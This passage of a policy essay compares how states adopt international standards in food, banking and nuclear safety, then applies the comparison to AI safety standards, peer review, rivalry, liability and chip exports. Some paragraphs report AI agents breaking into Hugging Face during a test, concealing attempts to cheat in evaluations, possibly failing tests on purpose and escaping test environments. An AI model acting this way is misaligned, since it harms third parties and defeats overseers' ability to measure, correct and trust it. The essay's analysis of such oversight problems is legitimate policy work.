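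- **Set a stricter rule.** The government needs a scientific justification, which in practice means a proper assessment of the risk.

The second agreement covers technical regulations, which are compulsory requirements for matters such as a product's labelling or design. Governments must use relevant international standards as a basis for these regulations, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. The agreement names no standard-setting body, so the parties to a dispute may also argue about what counts as an international standard.

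Peru used the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade to challenge a European Union regulation that allowed only one species of fish, found mainly in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". A Codex standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added the name of a country, region or species. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have based its regulation on that standard, and the EU changed its labelling rules the next year.

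The EU resisted much harder over beef. Codex had set limits for several growth hormones in 1995, whereas the EU banned meat from cattle treated with them. The United States and Canada complained, and in 1998 the Appellate Body ruled that the EU lacked an adequate risk assessment. It also held that a rule "based on" a standard need not conform to it, which gave governments more room to depart from standards than the original panel had allowed. The EU kept its ban, and from 1999 the United States imposed extra duties on $116.8 million of EU exports a year. Canada imposed smaller ones. A poorer country might have found these duties harder to bear.

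Legal force also made the standards harder to agree on, because governments have less reason to fight over a text they can ignore without consequence. Codex adopted the hormone limits by 33 votes to 29, and in 2012 it approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes livestock leaner, by 69 to 67.

Following Codex at home does not guarantee access to foreign markets, because an exporter has to meet the limit of the country that buys the food. Tsunehiro Otsuki, John Wilson and Mirvat Sewadeh studied trade between nine African and 15 European countries from 1989 to 1998. They predicted that strict EU limits on aflatoxin, a poison from mould, would reduce African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts by 64 per cent, or $670 million, compared with a Codex limit. The stricter limits would prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year. A later study of groundnuts, using data from after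 the EU had tightened its rules, found no significant loss and suggested that farmers' limited supply was the bigger obstacle.

### Markets, reputation and trade law compared

Fear of losing access to banks produced the fastest changes in law, including in countries that did not want to join. Concern for reputation left governments more choice, so they adopted the parts of Basel that suited them. Trade law changed the EU's rules on sardines but could not make it accept hormone-treated beef, which the public strongly opposed. Trade law has also become weaker because the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a dispute can therefore appeal and leave it unresolved.

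This ranking is rough because none of the fields isolates a single cause of adoption. The FATF combines its lists with peer review, and some countries adopted Basel rules on the IMF's advice. Small states may also follow Codex because they have no toxicologists to set their own limits, a reason unrelated to trade rulings.

### What would carry over to reactors and other technologies

The effect of the FATF's lists depends on thousands of banks that do business across borders every day and can each react to a listing on their own. Nuclear power has no comparable group of firms. A country may buy reactors once in a generation, from one of a handful of vendors, and a bad review published ten years later would not affect any sale.

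Decker and Rauhut (2016), in *The Quest for Nuclear Security Standards*, compared nuclear power with other industries and held more than 150 interviews. They concluded that following a standard helps a company stand out mainly in markets with many suppliers, buyers or transactions, and that a big buyer can require suppliers to follow one. For example, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers certifies manufacturers of nuclear components with its "N stamp", which China reportedly requires on the components it imports for its reactors. Market pressure may therefore work better on the companies that supply a plant than on the government that regulates it.

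Aviation shows that something like a listing can work for physical safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates whether other countries' regulators meet international standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States. The agency downgraded Mexico in 2021, and Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in 2023. The comparison with nuclear safety is imperfect, since aviation standards bind states unless they formally declare a difference, and planes, unlike reactors, cross borders.

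Trade law would be a poor substitute, because it mainly restrains rules that are too strict. An exporter will complain if a country's pesticide limit is stricter than the Codex one, but has no reason to if it is laxer. With reactors, the worry is usually that rules are too lax. The agreement on technical regulations also covers only goods, so it might apply to an imported pump but not to the independence of the regulator that inspects it. Software supplied online as a service would generally come under a separate agreement on services, in which international standards have a much smaller role.

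Compliance with food standards is also easier to verify than compliance with banking or nuclear standards. A laboratory can measure the pesticide in a shipment at the border, so adopting a rule without enforcing it is not enough to get the shipment accepted. No comparable test exists for how well a bank knows its customers or how independent a nuclear regulator is.

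## Borrowed expertise and peer review for AI safety standards

No international agency issues safety standards for the most capable AI models, so nobody can yet observe which states would adopt them. In nuclear safety, regulators short of experts had the clearest reason to borrow the IAEA's standards, and peer review missions helped mainly where a government already wanted to improve. Borrowed expertise and peer review can do little to encourage adoption of AI standards unless an agency has useful knowledge to share and states have regulators for it to review.

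### Who might issue the standards

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

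In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments "must explore all options", including a framework convention on AI safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). His wording is more tentative than the headline. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general principles and creates institutions but leaves most of the detail for later, as the 1992 climate treaty did. Balakrishnan added that the world might need an institution to set common technical standards for AI, and he gave the IAEA as one model.

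In May 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, spoke of building a global AI governance mechanism that China might join. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) likened such a body to the IAEA. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led forum in an article reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). The forum would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed them.

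The company's plan of 21 September is more detailed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes a system built on AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would coordinate the work with national industry bodies. The standards would cover three subjects:

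- how to measure progress towards AI that develops its own successors, including how much research AI already does without people inside a company
- how people should oversee that research, and which automated processes should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into its own law, almost exactly as states do with IAEA Safety Guides.

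Companies may also write standards themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Governments could adopt its standards, but they would be borrowing them from the firms they meant to regulate.

Two academic papers from 2023 proposed versions of an "IAEA for AI", neither of which exists. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes an organisation that would set standards for advanced models, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A separate commission would build scientific consensus. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies, with trade restrictions to enforce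 certification.

### The American and Chinese positions

The United States proposed the IAEA, and the Soviet Union was a member from the start. An AI agency would begin with less support. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). That week his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance and that countries should build their own ability to understand and use the technology (Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*).

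The administration has offered other governments an alternative. In June, State Department official Jacob Helberg urged them to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). It has also created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) outside the UN. In July, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, founded WAICO in Shanghai. Its founding agreement gives it the broad aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair. WAICO might issue safety standards, but it appears not to have published any for advanced models yet.

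A non-binding text should be easier for Washington to accept than a treaty, because it does not change American law. But Trump and Kratsios objected to international control in general, and some Americans regard Chinese proposals on AI governance as a bid for influence, as *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues. China has equal reason to distrust standards that an office of the US Commerce Department coordinates. The most likely result for the next few years may therefore be two or more sets of standards, with other countries choosing between them.

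### States that host frontier developers and states that do not

A few of the states that might adopt AI safety standards host frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of these companies are American, and China has the closest competitors. Nearly all other states mainly use models trained elsewhere. Britain and France are somewhere in between, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Mistral trains models in Paris.

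Borrowed expertise seems likely to matter most in the second group. A government with no frontier developer has few people who have trained or tested a frontier model, just as the United Arab Emirates had few reactor specialists in 2009. The United States has thousands of people with frontier model experience, so an international text would probably save it very little work.

But most of those American specialists work for the companies. A host government can ask them for advice, but Japan's experience before Fukushima shows the danger of a regulator asking operators what rules they would like. CAISI, the government's own source of expertise, lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026). A host state can therefore be short of experts inside government while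 its companies employ the best in the world. It might then value a standard written by people outside those companies.

The argument's second weakness is that a state saves nothing by borrowing a rule it has no use for. Burundi needs rules for radiotherapy machines far more than rules for reactor cores. Similarly, a country where nobody trains frontier models has little use for a standard on overseeing automated AI research. Two of the three subjects in OpenAI's plan concern what happens inside an AI company, so a country without one would have almost nothing to apply them to.

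### Rules for buying, using and reporting on AI

User states still have much to regulate because their hospitals, banks and tax offices use foreign models. They have to decide what a supplier must prove before a ministry signs a contract, who can switch a system off, and who must be told when it goes wrong.

| Subject | State that hosts frontier developers | State that uses foreign models |
|---|---|---|
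| Training and automated research | Needs rules for its own companies | Has little to regulate |
| Testing before release | Needs rules and access to unreleased models | Needs the results and someone able to judge them |
| Public purchasing | Needs contract terms and tests | Has the same need, with less bargaining power |
| Use in hospitals, banks and power grids | Needs rules for each use | Needs rules that suit local languages and services |
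| Incidents | Needs reports from developers | Needs reports from users and warnings from abroad |

The nuclear equivalent of the lower rows is the Code of Conduct on radioactive sources, which is relevant to almost every country. An AI agency that wanted many states to adopt its standards would do well to cover purchasing and incidents first.

Some work of this kind has begun. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has written about how to test whole AI systems rather than models alone. This matters to a user state because a hospital buys a model together with software, patient data and permission to take certain actions, and a model that passed laboratory tests may fail in that setting. France's institute has published advice for evaluators with little time, money or computing power. It recommends first working out which decision the results will inform, then starting with light tests and going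 deeper only if they reveal something.

Even so, an agency's text would help user states only to the extent that it improved on the best of the several texts they can already copy. The European Union has published a long and detailed AI Act, although it hosts few frontier developers. When it needed a code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, it recruited outside academics to lead the drafting. This suggests that not every user state is short of expertise. A small country could also borrow the EU's work without waiting for an agency, though that work was written for European courts and regulators.

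States also need trained staff to use borrowed expertise. The Barbados summit ended with a call for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropies give these countries access to shared regional pools of the chips that run AI models. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years (*China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, China Economic Review, 2026). Divided evenly among 130 countries, that would be about eight places each per year. Eight trained officials could make a real difference to a small ministry, and they might also prefer the standards of the country that trained them.

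For the gravest dangers, user states care less about adopting standards themselves than about host states adopting them. In September more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for binding government oversight of frontier models. Probably few of the signatories had many such models at home to oversee. Lithuania was in a similar position over the Belarusian nuclear plant at Ostrovets. A large number of adopters could therefore be misleading. If 150 states adopted a standard on training frontier models but the United States and China did not, almost every developer would carry on as before.

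### Whether an agency could know more than its adopters

The IAEA can lend expertise because its drafting committees bring together regulators who have supervised reactors for decades. Few governments have comparable experience with frontier models. An AI agency would have to recruit from AI companies, rely on the safety institutes, or put company staff on its committees and accept the conflict of interest. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that a government body can become skilled at testing models, but very few others have done so.

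Expert knowledge of AI also goes out of date much faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. It rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours twenty months later, although the later figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks.

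The safety institutes' international network also took about twenty months from its founding in November 2024 to complete its first guidance document. Over a drafting process that long, models would have gone from struggling with more than an hour's work to doing more than three working days of it. Quick revision would help, and non-binding texts such as the IAEA's Guides allow it. An agency could also put the fastest-changing material in its lowest tier of standards. For example, a list of worrying test scores might be outdated within one generation of models, while a requirement that outsiders test a model before release should last for several.

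Measurement is the harder problem. The IAEA's numerical limits depend on a settled way of measuring radiation, and AI has no equivalent. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many open questions about the science of evaluation and evaluators' independence, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI were giving outside evaluators more work.

Some models also interfere with the measurement. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an OpenAI test in 2026. It also reports that the agents had concealed attempts to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations. Unlike a reactor, a model might hide what an inspector is trying to measure, so before publishing a limit for a dangerous capability, an agency would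 need a test that a model could not deliberately fail.

An agency has a better chance of knowing more than its adopters about incidents. Each company sees its own accidents and near misses and has commercial reasons not to disclose them. An agency that received reports from every developer could notice that three companies had encountered the same fault, a pattern none of them could discover alone. Nuclear regulators have used a common severity scale for events since 1990, and OpenAI's plan calls for something similar. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane 2026), the company says it is developing a framework for reporting serious cases in which a model pursues an objective against human intentions.

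Even the United States would benefit from borrowing this kind of knowledge, because no American office can compel a Chinese company to report. But the agency would have it only if the host states let their companies share it, so the expertise it could lend to other countries would depend on the American and Chinese governments, which need it least.

### What existing reviews examine

Three international arrangements already examine AI safety in some way, and each reviews something different.

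The network of AI safety institutes is the closest equivalent to the IAEA's technical committees. In late 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, as the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, Germany and India are not members, although OpenAI's plan includes the German and Indian institutes among those it would build on.

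Members have tested models together at least three times. In a pilot, they tested one model on two software platforms and compared how their methods affected the results. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* covers lessons about the testing process, not the model's safety. In a second exercise, Singapore, Japan and Britain led tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)). This matters directly to user states because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Swahili. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

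The network completed its guidance at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing the aims of an evaluation and suitable benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities, and keeping proper logs. It is written for independent evaluators. It resembles an IAEA Guide because it is a non-binding text that several governments agreed on, but it has no Requirement above it. It explains how to test a model but doesn't set the result a model would need to count as safe enough to release.

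Companies review themselves under the Hiroshima process, which the Group of Seven (G7) began in 2023. The G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and the OECD publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow it. The questionnaire covers how a company identifies risks such as vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse. An answer in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes OpenAI's "holistic assessment of potential risks" before it releases a model. Unlike the Hiroshima process, an IRRS review of a nuclear regulator follows the questionnaire with a visit from foreign experts, who check the answers.

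The third arrangement is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. It writes annual reports on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and shorter briefs on new issues. Both are meant to inform a UN dialogue among governments, which next meets in New York in May 2027. The panel's first brief, in September 2026, dealt with the Hugging Face incident. It concluded that OpenAI's test had lacked basic cybersecurity precautions and that safeguards in general were not keeping pace with AI agents. The panel pointedly criticized the company's conduct but did not assess whether American regulators should have prevented it.

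| Arrangement | What it examines | Who does the work | Does it review a state's regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Models and methods of testing them | Government testers | No |
| Hiroshima reports | Companies' safety practices | The companies themselves | No |
| UN scientific panel | Research and incidents | Independent experts | No |

Peer review can still help states learn from each other without a formal verdict. When Kenyan and Japanese testers run the same evaluation and get different results, they have to find out why, and the less experienced team learns how the other works. Regulators on the IAEA's committees learn from each other in much the same way. But this learning reaches only ten members, most of them rich, and it improves their tests without pressing them to change their laws.

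### What a review of an AI regulator would need

An IRRS-style mission would need a regulator to review. Most AI safety institutes test models and give advice but cannot order a company to do anything. The EU's AI Office is an exception, since it enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In many other countries, responsibility for AI is divided among ministries and the regulators of privacy, finance or medicine, so reviewers would struggle to decide whose work to examine.

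Reviewers would also need a written standard to judge the regulator against. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's standards that specifies how independent a regulator should be or how many evaluators it needs. An agency could write one fairly soon, because these questions depend much less on the latest models. The nuclear standards on independence and staffing would be a reasonable first draft.

Such a mission to CAISI might report its missing leader, its silence and the doubts about its independence from the White House, which are the kinds of weakness that IRRS teams regularly find. But the American government would have to invite the team, which seems unlikely while it rejects international governance of AI. Qualified reviewers would also be difficult to find, because few governments outside the United States employ people who have tested an unreleased frontier model, and American officials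 seem very unlikely to open their files to Chinese officials.

Reviews may therefore start with willing governments in the middle, such as Canada or South Korea, which have institutes and belong to the network. They would probably learn something, although the effect would be as hard to measure as that of nuclear reviews. Trager and colleagues' plan to certify states would reach less willing governments, but only because they would lose trade if they refused.

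### Competition as a cost of adoption

Rivalry between the leading states can discourage them from adopting AI safety standards, a problem that was small in nuclear safety. Stricter reactor rules in France do not make another country more powerful, but a government that slows its AI developers to meet a standard may fear that a rival will take the lead, with economic and military consequences. Downs and colleagues' tariff model fits reactors poorly but AI much better, because a state that quietly lets its companies skip tests may gain an advantage over its rival.

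The effect of this fear depends on the kind of danger the standard reduces. Suppose, using invented figures, that two rival states host all the frontier developers and that each loses 4 by applying the standard. A state that applies it alone loses another 5 by falling behind, and its rival gains 5. In one version, each state that adopts the standard makes both states safer by 6. In the other, a single careless state can cause a disaster for both, so each gains 12 in safety if both adopt the standard and nothing otherwise.

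| | Each adoption makes both states safer | Safety improves only if both adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 8 each | 8 each |
| Neither adopts | 0 each | 0 each |
| A state that adopts alone | −3 | −9 |
| A state that holds out alone | 11 | 5 |

In the first version, each state does better by holding out, whatever its rival does, so neither adopts, even though both would be better off if both did. In the second, a state should adopt if it expects its rival to, because it then gets 8 rather than 5. If it doubts the rival, it should hold out. A shared danger can therefore give the states a common interest and still not be enough to make them adopt. Each also needs a way to check on the other, which a non-binding standard does not provide.

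How much developers lose by falling behind is disputed. Lehane argues that technical leadership will matter little if people and governments do not trust the technology enough to use it, which would mean that safer developers lose less than they fear. OpenAI has an interest in this view, since common rules would also slow its competitors. Its plan is still significant evidence because OpenAI would have to follow the standards. Balakrishnan was more pessimistic. He told the General Assembly that superpower rivalry and the companies' financial incentives had made it too late to call for a halt, although he thought safeguards were still possible.

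Suppose falling behind mattered less, so that a state adopting alone lost only 1 instead of 5 and its rival gained only 1. In the first version, each state would then do better by adopting, whatever its rival did. Rivals should therefore agree most easily on measures that hardly slow anyone down, such as reporting serious incidents. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. A few days later, Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN.

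Nuclear safety provides a precedent from a period of at least equal hostility. Five months after the Chernobyl accident, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which the IAEA administers. But the convention was binding, and radiation monitors in Sweden had already shown that a large release could not be hidden. AI incidents on a company's own computers might leave no trace abroad, so each country would have to trust the other to report all of them.

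## Legal exposure, customers, chip suppliers and insurers as pressure for AI standards

Most frontier AI developers are private, so lawsuits, sales contracts and insurance policies put pressure mainly on companies. A lawsuit may make a company more careful, but it does not oblige the company's government to adopt a standard. This pressure affects a state's choice of standards only if companies pass it on, usually by lobbying. Claims by other states and limits on chip exports can put pressure on governments more directly. In nuclear power, pressure on companies is often hard to separate from pressure on governments, because many reactor buyers are state-owned and lenders deal with their governments.

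### Whether states owe each other care over AI

Courts developed the duty of due diligence that states owe each other mainly in disputes over pollution and shipping. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty would cover cases such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers in another country.

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, argue that two existing duties of states apply to AI. The first is not to knowingly let others use a state's territory for acts that violate another state's rights. The International Court of Justice set out this duty in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The second is to prevent significant cross-border harm, even from lawful activities.

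A government can breach the 1949 rule if it should have known of the danger, even if it did not. Coco and Dias give the example of a state that lets its companies use facial recognition abroad on ethnic groups the software was not trained to recognise. AI is well known to fail outside the conditions it was trained for, so the government should have expected errors. To meet its duties, a state might have to assess risks in advance, require testing, keep people involved in decisions and regulate its companies.

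Kenny (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion about cyber operations, the closest field with a record of state practice, arguing that due diligence is always part of some more specific rule. Albania had to warn the warships because they had a right of passage, and that reasoning does not automatically extend to computer networks. Government experts at the United Nations agreed by consensus that due diligence in cyberspace is a voluntary norm, but some states argue that it is binding, according to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026).

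The type of harm also matters. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, limited its 2001 articles on cross-border harm to physical effects. The articles might therefore cover an AI agent wrecking a power station's turbines but not one stealing medical records. Coco and Dias reply that states have sometimes recognised other kinds of harm, such as the cost of relocating people.

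The Commission is now studying due diligence as a separate topic. In the talk *Due Diligence in International Law*, Ridings (2025), the lawyer leading the study, listed unresolved problems, including which rights of other states trigger the duty. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026) warned fellow members against treating environmental law as a template for all other areas. Oyarzábal also raised the possibility of making more use of non-binding texts, because they often describe the expected care in detail.

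Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to regulate the gravest dangers. They base this duty on the right to life combined with the precautionary principle, which calls for action against serious threats before the science is certain. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Even if a court accepted the argument, a state could probably comply by writing its own rules instead of adopting an agency's standards.

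A court that found a duty of care over AI would probably consult any relevant international standard, as the 2025 climate opinion suggests. But no agency has issued such a standard for frontier models, so a government cannot yet reduce its legal risk by adopting one. A claimant would also struggle to prove what went wrong. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, notes that it is difficult to trace how complex models reach their results.

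Incident reporting could make it easier to bring legal claims against states. In a 2021 report, UN experts described a state as knowing about harmful cyber activity if it was aware of the activity or had been notified in good faith, though they did not expect states to monitor everything. A government that had received several reports of AI agents escaping from tests would find it hard to claim ignorance after another escape. Government lawyers may therefore advise limiting what their states learn about incidents, even though reporting might otherwise be the easiest measure for rival states to agree on.

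### Claims against companies

People harmed by AI are more likely to sue a company than to persuade their government to sue another state. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that national liability laws fit cross-border AI poorly. In one example, a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on a downloadable American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient can sue the firm, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is also liable.

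Tran examines one possible model, nuclear law, which makes operators pay for accidents regardless of fault. Applying this rule to AI would help victims, but it would also change what a company gains by following a safety standard.

The figures below are invented. All except the percentages are in millions of dollars a year. An accident would cause $1 billion of damage. The company can ignore a standard, follow it only on paper or apply it properly.

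| | Ignore it | Paper only | Apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of following the standard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Yearly chance of an accident | 2% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Chance that a court finds fault | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| **Total cost if victims must prove fault** | **12** | **5** | **7** |
| **Total cost if fault is irrelevant** | **20** | **21** | **19** |

When victims must prove fault, the company has a strong reason to follow the standard, but it does best by following it only on paper. If the company is liable regardless of fault, it gains only by preventing accidents, and its incentive to apply the standard is weaker overall because a good record no longer helps in court. Applying the standard properly can become the cheapest choice under fault-based liability too, if the court can see behind the paperwork. For example, if internal emails raise the company's chance of losing to 70 per cent, following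 the standard only on paper costs 15, which is more than applying it properly.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive falls between these two systems. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that the claimant would face excessive difficulty proving it.

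A voluntary international standard has a smaller role under the directive. A manufacturer can cite it as evidence that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, but a court may still find the product defective. Only individuals can claim, and not for purely commercial losses. But they can bring a claim against an EU importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU, so importers have reason to ask foreign suppliers for proof of safety.

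The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and sometimes presume that a company's carelessness caused the harmful output. A standard would have mattered more under that law, because it could have helped show what a careful company does. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so fault-based claims remain under each member state's own law.

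California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, shows how a standard might matter in an American court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July attack on Hugging Face by agents running on experimental OpenAI models. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, and that this made the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

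The state is suing under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In its opening paragraphs, the complaint relies on what OpenAI knew and what it had told the public, not on a written standard for isolating dangerous models. If such a standard had existed, OpenAI could have cited it to show that it took accepted precautions, or the state could have used it to show which precautions OpenAI had missed.

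Claiming to follow a standard can create legal risk. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. A company that falsely claimed to comply with a standard would risk the same accusation, so some companies may prefer to promise less. A victory for California would change OpenAI's conduct but not the federal government's position on international standards.

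### How AI laws refer to standards

Some laws mention international standards but generally let companies choose which ones to follow. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. The law does not name a standard or require companies to meet one.

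The framework can still give a standard legal force. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer writes an international testing standard into its framework, it is legally bound to follow that standard, much as a borrower is bound by an IAEA standard written into a loan contract. But a company can avoid the obligation by describing its approach to standards vaguely.

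New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's text closely, so international standards should have much the same role there when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Texas offers companies a clearer reward for following standards. Under a law that took effect in January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows the US government's framework for managing generative AI risks or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. But the law bans only a few uses of AI, so the defence has limited value.

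The EU's AI Act gives standards the most weight. If a company follows a European standard that the Commission has officially recognised, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Trade law gives Codex food standards a similar presumption. Until such European standards exist for general-purpose models, companies can use the 2025 code of practice to show compliance.

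An international agency could not give its standards this status just by publishing them, because European standards bodies have to adopt the text first. These bodies have long-standing agreements for adopting international standards with little change, but they sometimes choose not to. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, but the European bodies decided to write a separate quality management standard for the AI Act, which is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights as well as risks to the organisation.

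The European bodies have also worked slowly, which is one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. An agency with a suitable text ready could have saved them time, so an international AI standard may be most likely to gain legal force in Europe if it is finished before the European one.

### From company demand to government rules

Differences between these laws are expensive for companies. New York will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. A company can meet both deadlines by following the shorter one, but it cannot easily satisfy two regulators that require different tests of the same model. If five governments each require tests costing $10 million, replacing them with one common set costing $15 million saves the company $35 million. That saving gives it good reason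 to ask its government to adopt the common set.

Companies can also spread a standard without any new law. A developer that has changed its model to satisfy European regulators may sell the same version everywhere, then ask other governments to impose the same rules on its competitors. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, discusses this as the "Brussels Effect" and "California Effect". This process usually spreads the rules of a powerful market, so it would help an agency's standards only if that market had adopted them.

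Companies gain from uniform rules even when the rules are weak, which is a problem for safety. If a company would otherwise spend $50 million on different jurisdictions' tests, a common set costing $5 million would save it $45 million, but it might also be content with no tests at all. American AI companies complained about the growing number of state laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The complaints therefore led to an attempt to remove state rules, not to the adoption of an international standard.

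OpenAI's September proposal for international standards is better evidence that demand for uniform rules can encourage states to adopt standards. The reactor industry also wants regulators to align their rules. But reactor vendors can point to detailed existing IAEA standards, whereas AI companies would be helping to write the standards they wanted governments to adopt.

In a state without a frontier developer, this pressure would come from other companies. A Kenyan firm selling medical software to European hospitals might ask its government to recognise the standards those hospitals require. Recognition would probably begin with one product or industry, since a government can help a software exporter without regulating frontier training.

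### Counterparts to the vendor and the lender

A reactor buyer depends on a few vendors and lenders for years, and some of them can insist on IAEA standards. AI companies also depend on suppliers and sources of money, but none of those listed here appears to require an international safety standard for frontier models.

| Source of pressure | Who feels it | Usual conditions today | International safety standard for frontier models |
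|---|---|---|---|
| Governments that control chip exports | States and companies | Who may use the chips, and how securely | Not required |
| Cloud providers | Developers and other customers | Payment and rules against misuse | Not required |
| Investors | Developers | Growth and disclosure of risks | Not required |
| Insurers | Companies that make or use AI | Exclusions, or audits for special cover | Not required; some use private standards |
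| Government buyers | Suppliers | National rules on security and performance | Not required |

Chip exports give governments the strongest leverage. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. Each of the sensitive export-controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. AI companies also have to keep returning to their suppliers, because staying at the frontier requires new chips every few years, whereas a nuclear lender has little power left once it has paid out the loan.

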